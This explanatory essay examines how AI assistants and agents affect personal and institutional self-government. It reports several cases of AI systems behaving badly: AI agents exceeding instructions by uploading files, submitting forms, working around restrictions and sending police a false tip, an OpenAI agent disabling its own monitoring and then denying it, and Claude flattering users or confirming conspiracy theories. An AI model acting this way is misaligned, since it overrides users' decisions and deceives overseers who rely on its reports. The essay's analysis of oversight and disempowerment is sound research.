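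In one group of about 50 cases, users came to regret messages that Claude had drafted for them or coached them to write to romantic interests, relatives and former partners. The summary illustrates their reactions with phrases such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These cases are the study's best evidence that people acted against their own values, but people also regret sincere messages that get a cold reply. The instructions tell Opus not to count choices that merely turned out badly, though a brief complaint in a chat may not show whether the user regrets acting against their values or only regrets the outcome.

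People who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept them. Some ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of a conspiracy theory that Claude had confirmed, and they thanked Claude for opening their eyes.

### The rise over time and users' approval

Sharma and colleagues studied changes between October 2024 and November 2025 using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic keeps these conversations longer. Disempowerment potential became more common, especially from about June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had been released shortly before, but the increase took months, so the new models can't be the whole explanation.

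Personal topics became more common among the rated conversations, but the potential for lost autonomy also rose within those topics. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. Or programmers may have had fewer failures to complain about as models improved, so that people in distress made up a larger share of those giving ratings. The data can't separate these explanations.

Users gave a thumbs up to about 80% of rated conversations, and to a larger share of those with moderate or severe potential. Approval was also above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. It was much lower where they had acted on Claude's guidance and regretted it, which is expected because regret was part of the definition.

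High approval doesn't show that these users wanted to be dependent. A thumbs up means that someone liked a conversation, while Frankfurt's test requires them to endorse their own wish to let Claude decide. High approval also doesn't show that Claude harmed them, since a person in trouble may have good reason to welcome a direct answer. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that returned the decision to them.

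Companies train assistants partly with preference models, which are programs that predict which replies people will like. To find out whether these models encourage disempowerment, Sharma and colleagues created 360 conversations that invited disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies that an Anthropic preference model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were.

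The labels can be debatable. In one of their examples, a user who had a report due and had not eaten by one o'clock asked the assistant to "just decide for me". In one reply, the assistant told the user to eat, take a short break and then work for 45 minutes. In the other, it gave similar advice but ended by asking what sounded more doable. The preference model scored the first reply 0.838 and the second −0.139, and the researchers classed the first as supporting disempowerment. That seems wrong if Prunkl is right about delegation, because the user freely handed over a small decision and could take it back at any time. The researchers acknowledge that their grader sometimes distinguished between replies with identical advice only because one added a phrase such as "you know best".

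### Scoring the assistant's behaviour

The benchmark *HumanAgencyBench* uses invented requests, so its scores don't depend on guesses about what real users value. Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 500 requests for each of six behaviours. Another OpenAI model, o3, scored the replies of 25 models by deducting points for listed faults.

| Behaviour | What earns a high score | Average score | What it assumes self-government needs |
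|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial missing information | 24.2% | Help that fits the person's actual goal |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respecting an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, even if it costs money | 42.1% | Actions that follow the person's own norms |
| Correct misinformation | Pointing out a false claim unasked | 39.6% | An accurate understanding of the situation |
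| Defer important decisions | Returning a major life choice to a user who begs for an answer | 39.2% | Being the source of one's own actions |
| Encourage learning | Guiding the user without giving the answer | 33.5% | The ability to think a subject through |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to be the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% | Remaining a distinct individual |

Four of the six behaviours draw on the enactivist conditions for agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed, which don't require anyone to reflect on their desires. The behaviours can also conflict. An assistant respects the palindrome lover by following their wishes, but it has to resist the wishes of someone who wants it to make a major decision. Models from xAI, the maker of Grok, did well on behaviours that fit with following instructions and badly on the two that most require resisting them.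 Anthropic's models had the best overall results but the worst on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%. An overall score would hide these differences, and Sturgeon and colleagues advise against using the benchmark as a ranking.

They also asked 468 people to judge 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, o3's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while individual raters' agreement with the other raters' average score was 0.32. Some raters may have been careless, but people may also disagree about what supporting someone's agency means.

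The newest models tested included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so the scores don't describe today's assistants. This behaviour can change quickly between models. Three Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% on maintaining social boundaries, but the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 12.7%. Because every test is a single invented request, the benchmark measures possible causes of lost autonomy and can't show whether anyone lost it.

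### Who leads the task

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports more reassuring results from 249,834 Claude conversations in April and May 2026. It uses a five-level scale from the AI acting alone to complete human control. In 72% of conversations the person led and Claude assisted, while in 18.2% Claude worked with little or no human input. People also used Claude's output unchanged less often as the stakes rose, from 21% of the time for trivial tasks to 13% for the most serious.

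This scale measures agency, which people can have while acting on values that aren't their own. For example, someone who tells Claude exactly what to put in a break-up message is leading the task, but if they decided to break up because Claude had called their partner toxic, Sharma and colleagues would still see potential for disempowerment in the conversation.

Shao and colleagues work at Stanford and were free to publish results that Anthropic disliked, but Claude still assigned the labels. For each question, they compared Claude's answers with their own on ten public conversations. Claude's accuracy was 56% at first, and they reworded the instructions until it reached 100% on those ten. This doesn't show that the instructions work on other conversations. Anthropic (2026), which describes the programme that gave outside teams this access, reports that some questions that worked well on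 public conversations produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the private conversations.

### Three weeks of flattery

Experiments can show whether an assistant's behaviour changes people, which transcripts alone can't. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, participants rated flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. This is consistent with the high approval of flagged Claude conversations, and makes it less likely that the approval came only from unusual raters.

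*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most discussed personal dilemmas in 12 sessions with an AI set to agree with them, stay neutral or challenge them, and the rest had no assigned AI. People with the agreeable AI still preferred advice from friends and family, but their preference was 0.37 points weaker than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70). They spent no less time with other people, and their intellectual humility did not change.

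These effects are small, and the researchers chose dilemmas in which agreement was likely to be unwise. But the effects matter for relational accounts of autonomy, because friends and relatives are the people most likely to challenge a user's judgment. A transcript would not reveal the effects, since it would show only a pleasant conversation. In another experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful.

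### What a longer study would add

If Nadia asks her assistant to polish her application letter, the transcript may not mention her week running the ward, her friend's objections or whether she could write the letter alone. Researchers would learn more by following volunteers like her for a year or longer. They could record what each volunteer cares about at the start, and randomly give some of them an assistant that asks for their view before offering its own. Later they could test all the volunteers' skills without AI, and ask friends whether each volunteer still explains and defends decisions.

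Researchers could also show people how a decision formed and ask whether they still endorse it. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* tried something similar on a small scale.

In a 2026 study, 22 adults chatted for a month with an AI companion called Day, and the researchers then revealed the goal Day had been pursuing in each conversation. This let them ask participants about influence they had not known of at the time. Interviews suggested that control had shifted turn by turn, as participants set boundaries and Day steered the conversation. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it can't show how Day changed the participants.

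Interviews can also reveal dependence that people never mention to a chatbot. Young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything* described losing confidence as their abilities faded, and some felt distress when they could not use AI. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), which concerns personal questions with no correct answer, notes that people who defer to AI may feel less ownership of their judgments, but that this effect remains unclear. Repeated interviews could show whether people's sense of ownership declines over time and whether it recovers when they use AI less.

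A longer study would also have problems. People may behave differently when they know researchers are following them, and people in crisis are among the least likely to volunteer. Values also change over a year without AI, so the study would need a comparison group. If the groups' values came to differ, the researchers would know the assistant had made a difference, but they would still need a theory of autonomy to say whether the new values were any less the person's own.

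## When an AI agent acts on a person's behalf

A person can reject bad advice from an AI assistant before it has any effect, but an AI agent can act on its mistakes without giving the person that chance. Nadia can ignore her assistant's bad ranking of three jobs, but if it accepts one of them by email, the hospital has her answer before she has checked it.

Handing over the last stage is not in itself a loss of autonomy, as Prunkl's example of Sarah's shopping showed. Sarah gave her friend John a mandate, which is a task and the authority to carry it out. He filled its gaps by choosing the food, acted by buying it, and reported back when he came home with the bags. She could also have stopped him or sent something back. An AI agent that writes to employers for someone goes through the same steps, and at any of them the result can stop being the person's own act.

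### What the instruction leaves open

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), distinguishes tightly specified tasks from open-ended ones, in which the AI agent may set its own sub-goals. "Accept the ten o'clock interview on Tuesday" is tightly specified, but suppose Nadia tells her assistant, "Deal with the hospital about the management job." She may have been thinking only of scheduling, but her words could also cover accepting an offer. If it never occurred to her that an offer might arrive, she did not decide to let the assistant accept one.

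No instruction covers every case, and people who had to foresee them all would save little time by delegating, so the assistant has to infer what Nadia would want. It can check her calendar for a free interview slot, but whether she wants to manage depends on her values. Her notes mention a colleague's compliment about her management and her own tiredness on the ward, and an assistant could wrongly conclude that any management job would suit her. Tomašev and colleagues think that when success is a matter of preference, as in designing a logo, a person typically has to specify the values and give feedback during the work.

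Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. Current AI systems have a wide zone because they tend to comply with any request that doesn't violate a safety rule. The researchers want AI agents to recognise when a permitted request is too ambiguous to carry out without asking for clarification. Nadia's assistant could ask her whether dealing with the hospital includes accepting an offer.

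### Approval and steps that nobody can undo

Nadia could require the assistant to get her approval before it sends anything, but this protects her only if she reads what she approves. After forty polite replies about dates and documents, she may approve the acceptance without reading it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests start approving them by default, which leaves them with authority in name but little connection to the result. They cite Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for arrangements in which a person without real control is there mainly to take the blame.

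One proposed remedy is to match the approval to the task. Routine work that is easy to undo can go ahead under a standing permission. In high-stakes areas, the AI agent gets permission for one task at a time, and it must always ask for explicit confirmation before an irreversible or highly consequential step.

A simple calculation shows the case for asking selectively. Suppose a question costs Nadia c minutes, the chance that she would object to the assistant's choice is q, and a wrong choice costs her L minutes. Asking saves her time on average if

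q × L > c.

Suppose an AI assistant is handling a woman's job search. Asking her a question takes one minute, and there is a 5% chance she would object to a choice it made without asking. If moving a badly chosen interview takes ten minutes, the expected loss from not asking is half a minute, so the assistant should just pick a slot. If accepting a job offer by mistake would lead to 3,000 minutes of apologies and new applications, the expected loss is 150 minutes, so it should ask.

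But if the assistant became so good at predicting her choices that q fell to 0.01%, the expected loss would be 0.3 minutes, and this rule would wrongly tell it to accept the job without asking. A friend who is certain that Nadia will say yes to a marriage proposal still can't say yes for her. Sarah only wants suitable food when she buys groceries, so a correct prediction is enough, but Nadia also has reason to want to choose her career herself.

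Tomašev and colleagues give sending an external email and drafting one as examples of irreversible and reversible acts, respectively. This distinction is too coarse for Nadia, because confirming an interview and accepting a job both involve sending an external email. If the assistant asked before sending every such email, she would soon be approving them out of habit again. Whether it needs to ask should depend on what the email commits her to.

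### Reports, corrections and expired permission

Nadia can correct only what she knows about. If the assistant reports that it has "replied to the hospital", that is true but leaves out the acceptance, and she may lose the hours in which she could easily have withdrawn it. A false report is worse, because she might go on weighing a choice that the assistant has already made for her. One AI agent at OpenAI gave a false report when it denied having weakened a safety monitoring system, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

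Asking the assistant to explain itself may not help either. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the reasoning a model writes out does not always match what happens inside it. Nadia's folder of sent messages is better evidence than the assistant's summary.

Nadia can withdraw her permission, but she may forget she gave it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes digital credentials that tie an AI agent to a responsible person, expire at a set time, and can be revoked sooner if something goes wrong. An instruction Nadia gave in spring would then lapse before autumn, when she might want something else.

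Expiry dates are harder to rely on when one AI agent hands part of a task to another. Tomašev and colleagues would let the first agent pass on only the permissions needed for that part, and revoking a permission would apply all the way down the chain. They also propose points at which an agent must either accept full liability for whatever follows or stop and ask the person for new authority. The first option makes sense only if a company or insurer accepts the liability, since software can't pay compensation. The second fits self-government better because it returns the decision to the person. Their framework is still a design, and we don't yet know how well people would use it.

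### AI agents that exceeded their instructions

All these limits depend on the AI agent keeping to them. In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) reports that in one case an AI agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user.

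The next month, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and had worked around data access restrictions. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a test in which a Claude model had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On one page, it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The tip went to spam, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them more than two months later.

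Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour it reported to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. A persistent assistant might find that the hospital's offer expires at midnight, fail to reach Nadia, and accept the job for her so that her application doesn't lapse.

Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. They came from evaluations and internal use, so they don't show how often assistants people use at home exceed their instructions. Still, they suggest that telling an AI agent to stop at a certain point is a weak safeguard. If Nadia never wants her assistant to accept a job without her, she would be safer with one that can draft messages to the hospital but can't send them.

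### What the law says about representatives

The law has rules for when one person's act counts as another's. Lawyers call the representative an agent and the person represented the principal. The relationship arises when both people agree that the representative will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, according to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law quoted in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025). The principal must remain able to assess the representative's work, give instructions and end the arrangement. The representative has a fiduciary duty, which *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains as a duty to act only for the principal's benefit.

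A representative can bind the person they represent, called the principal, without a specific instruction for each act. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes actual authority, which the principal gives expressly or by implication, from ostensible authority, which depends on what the principal led someone else to believe. Suppose a hospital offers Nadia a job. She tells the hospital that her sister will speak for her, but privately tells her sister not to accept. If her sister accepts anyway, the hospital may be able to hold Nadia to it, because it reasonably relied on what Nadia said.

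This rule protects people who deal with representatives and can't check every private instruction. It also means that an act can bind someone who didn't want it, so legal responsibility is poor evidence of self-government. A principal can adopt an unauthorised act afterwards, which is called ratification, but generally only if they know the material facts.

AI systems fit these rules badly. According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), there seems to be a consensus that they cannot be agents at common law. They can't agree to serve a principal, and the *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, an acceptance from Nadia's account could bind her much as if she had typed it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a system that would let the hospital check automatically whether an AI agent has authority for what it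 is doing. If Nadia's permission covered only interviews, the hospital would know not to rely on the acceptance.

*Governing AI Agents* still uses agency law to analyse the problems AI agents raise, and its most useful idea for Nadia's case is the duty of loyalty. An assistant that favoured employers who paid its maker would fail a fiduciary standard even if it followed every instruction. But the company would have to bear this duty, because nobody can hold a program to it. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, warn that companies may have an incentive to present their models as agents, since this can shift blame from the companies to the models.

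### Acting while the person is away

*From Assistants to Agents*, an article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, gives a relational account of "co-agency" that covers the person, the AI and the institutions around them. Its author writes in *Behind the Paper* that the usual views of AI, as a tool or as an independent actor, both seemed incomplete. In the co-agency account, an AI system's apparent initiative depends on human decisions, technical design and institutional goals. The account describes any arrangement in terms of initiative, the scope of the AI's decisions, oversight and who is responsible.

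If Nadia's assistant answers the hospital unprompted, may say whatever the correspondence requires, and sends her a summary every Friday, it has a lot of initiative and scope but little oversight. That is an obvious weakness, but we can't tell from these three dimensions whether an acceptance the assistant sent on Monday was Nadia's own act.

Extended cognition gives limited support for saying that it was. The Tetris button works while the player is thinking, but the assistant may accept the job while Nadia sleeps after a night shift. She isn't deliberating then, so the assistant can't be taking part in her deliberation. Hernández-Orallo and Vold would call this a collaboration, not an extension of her mind. A defender could answer that people keep their beliefs while they sleep, and that the assistant acted on notes containing Nadia's beliefs. But Inga believes that the museum is on 53rd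 Street even while she sleeps, and having that belief doesn't mean she has decided to go there.

An act can still be Nadia's if she is absent when it happens. If she writes an acceptance at nine in the evening and schedules it for midnight, she may be asleep when it goes out, but it is entirely her act because she had already decided everything that mattered. An AI agent can likewise carry out a person's decision in their absence, but only if the person has already made that decision.

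The same distinction helps show when a person can answer for what an agent did. When a friend asks why she chose an interview on Thursday, Nadia can say that she told the assistant to avoid the day after a night shift. She may not know how the assistant compared the slots, but she can defend the purpose it served. If the friend asks why she took the job, saying that she told the assistant to deal with the hospital explains how the message was sent, but not why she wanted to manage. Explaining the instruction is enough only when it contains the person's reasons for the choice.

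### Nadia's message of acceptance

Suppose the hospital offers Nadia the management post and her assistant replies, "I am delighted to accept." That reply could have come about in very different ways.

| What happened before the message | Did Nadia decide to take the job? | What can she tell her friend? |
|---|---|---|
| She told the assistant to accept if the post included one day a week with patients, and it did | Yes | Why that day made the job worth taking |
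| She told it to deal with the hospital, and it inferred that she wanted the job | No | Why she delegated her correspondence |
| She approved the message without reading it | No, though she authorised sending it | Why she trusted the assistant |
| She told it to ask before accepting, and it accepted anyway | No | That she had reserved the decision for herself |

The hospital might be able to hold her to the acceptance in all four cases, because it sees only a message from her account. Even the first case depends on the offer being roughly what she expected. If the offer also required her to be on call every other weekend, it would still meet her condition about patients, but the assistant would have accepted an offer she had not considered. She could prevent this by telling the assistant to stop if the terms contain anything she has not mentioned.

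Suppose instead that the assistant inferred her wish, and Nadia finds the message the next morning. If she writes back at once, the hospital can probably turn to another candidate with little trouble. But if a report is so vague that she doesn't learn of the acceptance for three weeks, her ward may have started to replace her and the specialist clinical job may have gone to someone else.

She could also read the offer, talk to her partner and decide that she does want the post. The acceptance would become hers from that point, much as a principal can ratify what a representative did. But withdrawing would be embarrassing, and she might persuade herself that she had wanted the job all along. To guard against that, she can ask herself whether she would send the acceptance now if the hospital were still waiting for her answer.

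## When institutions delegate judgment to AI

Perhaps no single person at the hospital decided to offer Nadia a job. Two interviewers scored her, a committee ranked the candidates and a finance office approved the salary. If AI systems take over those steps, the hospital will still hire people, but it may no longer be clear whose judgment its hiring decisions reflect.

### How a group can have a judgment of its own

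The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organisation can be an agent, with beliefs and aims that are more than the sum of its members' views. Part of their case rests on a puzzle about voting. For example, a panel of three officials might have to pay a benefit if the claimant is unable to work and has savings below a limit.

| Official | Unable to work? | Savings below the limit? | Pay? |
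|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each official is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the payment that follows from them. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can always give consistent answers if it must accept any consistent set of opinions, weigh members equally, and settle every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. The panel can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the two conditions and letting those results determine the payment. It then pays, although two of its three members would have refused. The judgment belongs to the panel, which can give reasons for it.

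Tomczyk would not call such a panel an agent under the account that ties agency to intentions, and argues that only the enactivist account can show that a group is an autonomous agent. List and Pettit disagree because they think a group has intentions if it is organised so that stable beliefs and aims guide what it does.

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins reached a related view by watching sailors at work. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he describes how a US Navy crew worked out its ship's position near land. Sailors on each side of the ship sighted landmarks and reported the bearings by telephone. Another sailor wrote them down, and another drew a line on the chart for each bearing. The ship was where three lines crossed. The procedure included a check, because the lines usually formed a small triangle instead of meeting at a point, and a large triangle was a sign of a mistake. For Hutchins,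 the thinking took place across the people, instruments and chart together.

A crew can lose its check on an automated system without noticing. In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket, about 17 miles off course. The cable to its satellite navigation antenna had come loose more than a day earlier. The officers kept plotting the ship's position, but they relied on the same faulty unit each time and didn't compare it with another source, so their plotting could not reveal the error.

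### What self-government means for an institution

By analogy with a person, an institution governs itself if it acts on purposes set by its own legitimate procedures, decides for reasons it has accepted, and can notice and correct its departures from them. It can still do all of this if it delegates some tasks, as the panel would if it had an AI system add up a claimant's savings. But if a model recommends refusal and the panel adopts the recommendation, the panel has reached a conclusion without deciding whether either condition is met. If the claimant asks why, the panel can only report the recommendation, as Nadia would if she told her friend that the management job had ranked first.

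An institution can have excellent reasons of its own while the people it governs are not self-governing. A benefits department, for example, might give claimants and voters no say in its decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes collective influence as people's practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. It warns that formal authority could remain after people lost this influence. Oshana similarly judges personal autonomy by the power people really have.

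### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose this power permanently even if no AI system tries to seize it. They start from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems depend on their work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, so firms have to employ people and please them. States depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that live on oil revenue instead of taxes can be less responsive to their citizens.

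If AI replaces human work, people will have less power to influence institutions through their labor and spending. Workers who strike have little leverage when a firm can run without them, and people without wages have less to spend. Firms and states would face pressure to make this change anyway, because those that kept strict human oversight could lose to rivals that didn't. Culture would change too. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them have tended to die out with those communities, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideas after the communities are gone.

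Kulveit and colleagues add that AI may pursue existing harmful incentives more effectively than people do, and that attempts to repair one social system can weaken another. Suppose a state taxes AI profits to support citizens who can no longer earn. Citizens then depend on the state for income when it no longer needs their taxes. People could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, even if each AI system had followed its instructions.

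*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a loop in which institutions treat human deliberation as a cost and delegate more to AI, so people lose the ability to contest what the systems do. *Who's in Charge?* suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win because they are efficient, but their members no longer act on their own values, important work could gradually stop reflecting what people want even while humans are still doing it.

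### Objections to the argument

In *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, Tom Davidson accepts that wages may vanish but points out that people would still own capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, and if they do, governments can tax them. Davidson concludes that a few people would end up with most of the power, rather than everyone losing it. Davidson guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is ten times as likely as all humans losing power even though developers have solved technical alignment.

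This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would be disempowered, but it gives little reason to think people would still govern themselves. A benefit claimant has no more say under a hundred owners than under a machine. Ownership also depends on a state to enforce it, so the burden would again shift to the state.

Davidson also doubts that political leaders and heads of AI companies would let themselves lose power, since truthful AI advisers could warn them. But people can keep formal power after losing real power. British officials, for example, act in the name of a king who decides almost nothing. The comparison is limited because English kings did not lose their power unnoticed. Parliament fought and beheaded one, and later drove out another.

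Some critics deny that the loss would be bad. Davidson argues that human decision-makers are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so refusing to hand control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. In a comment on Kulveit's (2025) forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett compares humanity to the aristocracy, which lost influence with the industrial revolution, a decline few people regret. But aristocrats became citizens with the same rights as others, and *Gradual Disempowerment* gives reasons to doubt that people would keep anything comparable. Davidson's point is stronger for applying rules than for choosing them. Claimants mostly want the right payment, so a more accurate system serves them if they can still challenge it and voters can still change the rules. But people have reason to want a part in choosing the rules, even if a machine would choose better.

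Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that would slow them down. The argument describes a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas people usually interpret new technologies, organise and fight over them. Davidson adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this reply and argue that AI would also weaken the means of resistance, such as strikes, protests and officials' refusals. The argument seems right that people's influence rests heavily on being needed. But it doesn't establish how strong each pressure is, so it gives more reason to watch for the process than to predict the outcome.

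### One mistake in 100,000 claims

Kulveit and colleagues argue that bureaucracies stay tied to human values partly because officials use discretion when interpreting the rules they apply. Keeping officials in place might therefore seem enough to preserve this protection.

A hypothetical department decides 100,000 benefit claims with a model's help. The model's recommendation is wrong in 5% of cases, always because it recommends refusing an eligible person whose working hours vary from week to week. Officials override 2% of recommendations, at the same rate whether the model is right or wrong. Of their 2,000 overrides, 100 correct a mistake and 1,900 replace a right answer with a wrong one. Although officials were free to override any recommendation, 4,900 of the model's errors remain, all affecting people with variable hours.

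In a second hypothetical case, officials decide the claims without a model and also get 5% wrong, but for unrelated reasons. In both cases, 10,000 of the claimants have varying hours. The table leaves out the 1,900 scattered errors that the overrides added.

| | Model with random overrides | Officials deciding separately |
|---|---|---|
| Errors after the first decision | 4,900 | 5,000 |
| Share of claimants with varying hours who suffer one | 49% | 5% |
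| Errors left after everyone affected gets a second decision | 4,802 | 250 |

A second official usually corrects the first one's mistake, but running the model again produces the same mistake. The officials' errors are also spread evenly across everyone, whereas the model's errors exclude about half of one group. Real officials are less independent than this because they share training, manuals and prejudices, so 250 is a best case.

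One advantage of the model is that its shared errors are easier to fix once someone looks for them. An auditor who checked 100 claims from people with varying hours would find about 49 wrong refusals, and one change to the model could prevent such refusals, whereas no single change would prevent 5,000 unrelated mistakes. Until someone looks, however, a shared error does more harm than unrelated ones. Random overrides don't help the department find shared errors, because they don't show where the model fails.

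### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the effects of a shared error. From 2015 to 2019, the government used the scheme to recover welfare payments it believed people had received by under-reporting their earnings. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, but the tax office supplied figures for longer periods, often a year. If people did not provide other evidence, the scheme divided the total evenly across the fortnights.

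If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and truthfully reported no income while on benefits for the other six, the scheme averaged the earnings to A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights. The person then seemed to have hidden earnings in every fortnight on benefits. In 2021 the Federal Court put the debts unlawfully claimed from about 433,000 people at A$1.76 billion or more. A royal commission, an independent public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

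The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI, and its worst faults came from human decisions. Officials chose to treat an average as proof of a debt, although government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this might not be consistent with the law. They also chose to make people disprove debts with payslips that were sometimes years old. Staff had sometimes averaged by hand before the scheme began.

Automation greatly increased the scale and removed a human check. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, often by contacting employers. At its height, the automated system started about that many investigations a week, and it could issue debts without anyone examining the person's earnings. A false assumption that a careful investigator might have caught in one file determined the result in hundreds of thousands.

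Some people inside the system did catch the error. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department in 2017 to warn that the debts were wrong. Members of the tribunal that heard appeals ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department accepted those rulings in the individual cases but did not appeal, which could have led to a binding judgment. It kept using averaging for everyone else until a court case forced it to concede in 2019. Its staff could reason well enough, but the department had no effective way for their objections to change its decisions. On List and Pettit's view, that is a fault in the group agent, and adding more humans to the process would not by itself have fixed it.

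### What human overseers catch

Officials who use algorithms at work often accept their recommendations. In 2014, Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the profile, but Jędrzej Niklas and colleagues reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015) that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. The system may have been nearly always right, but staff also had little time for each case, and some feared having to justify a change to their supervisors.

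Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found more encouraging behaviour at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). A technical fault had caused the hotline's risk-scoring tool to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. They could consult the caller's account and other records, so they had their own view to compare with the score. Their overrides were therefore informative, unlike those in the imagined benefits department.

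In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for such oversight. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies can make a flawed system look legitimate while shifting blame to front-line staff. Green would instead require agencies to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and to let the public review that evidence. This would place the judgment with the institution that decides whether to automate.

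The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to interpret a system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. The department with 4,900 standing errors could plausibly meet all these requirements, because none of them covers how many errors overseers have to catch. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a warning that too many people see human oversight as a panacea.

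Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change its wording but postponed it from August 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits decisions, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For those products, the European Commission may limit the requirement where other EU law protects people at least as well. Systems in use before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits model that a department installs in 2027 could therefore run for about three years before it has to comply.

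The same regulation relaxed a duty that affects the people who oversee AI. Organisations once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU has only gained time.

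### Depending on a supplier

An institution that oversees its model well may still be unable to replace it. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, a report on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) gives the report's main examples as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. These companies used such models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

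The chairs compare the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), models are harder to trace than equipment because a company can adapt and rename one and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Replacing a model can take months. New licences also require certain large companies to negotiate their own agreements with the developer, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting other countries' access to China's best models.

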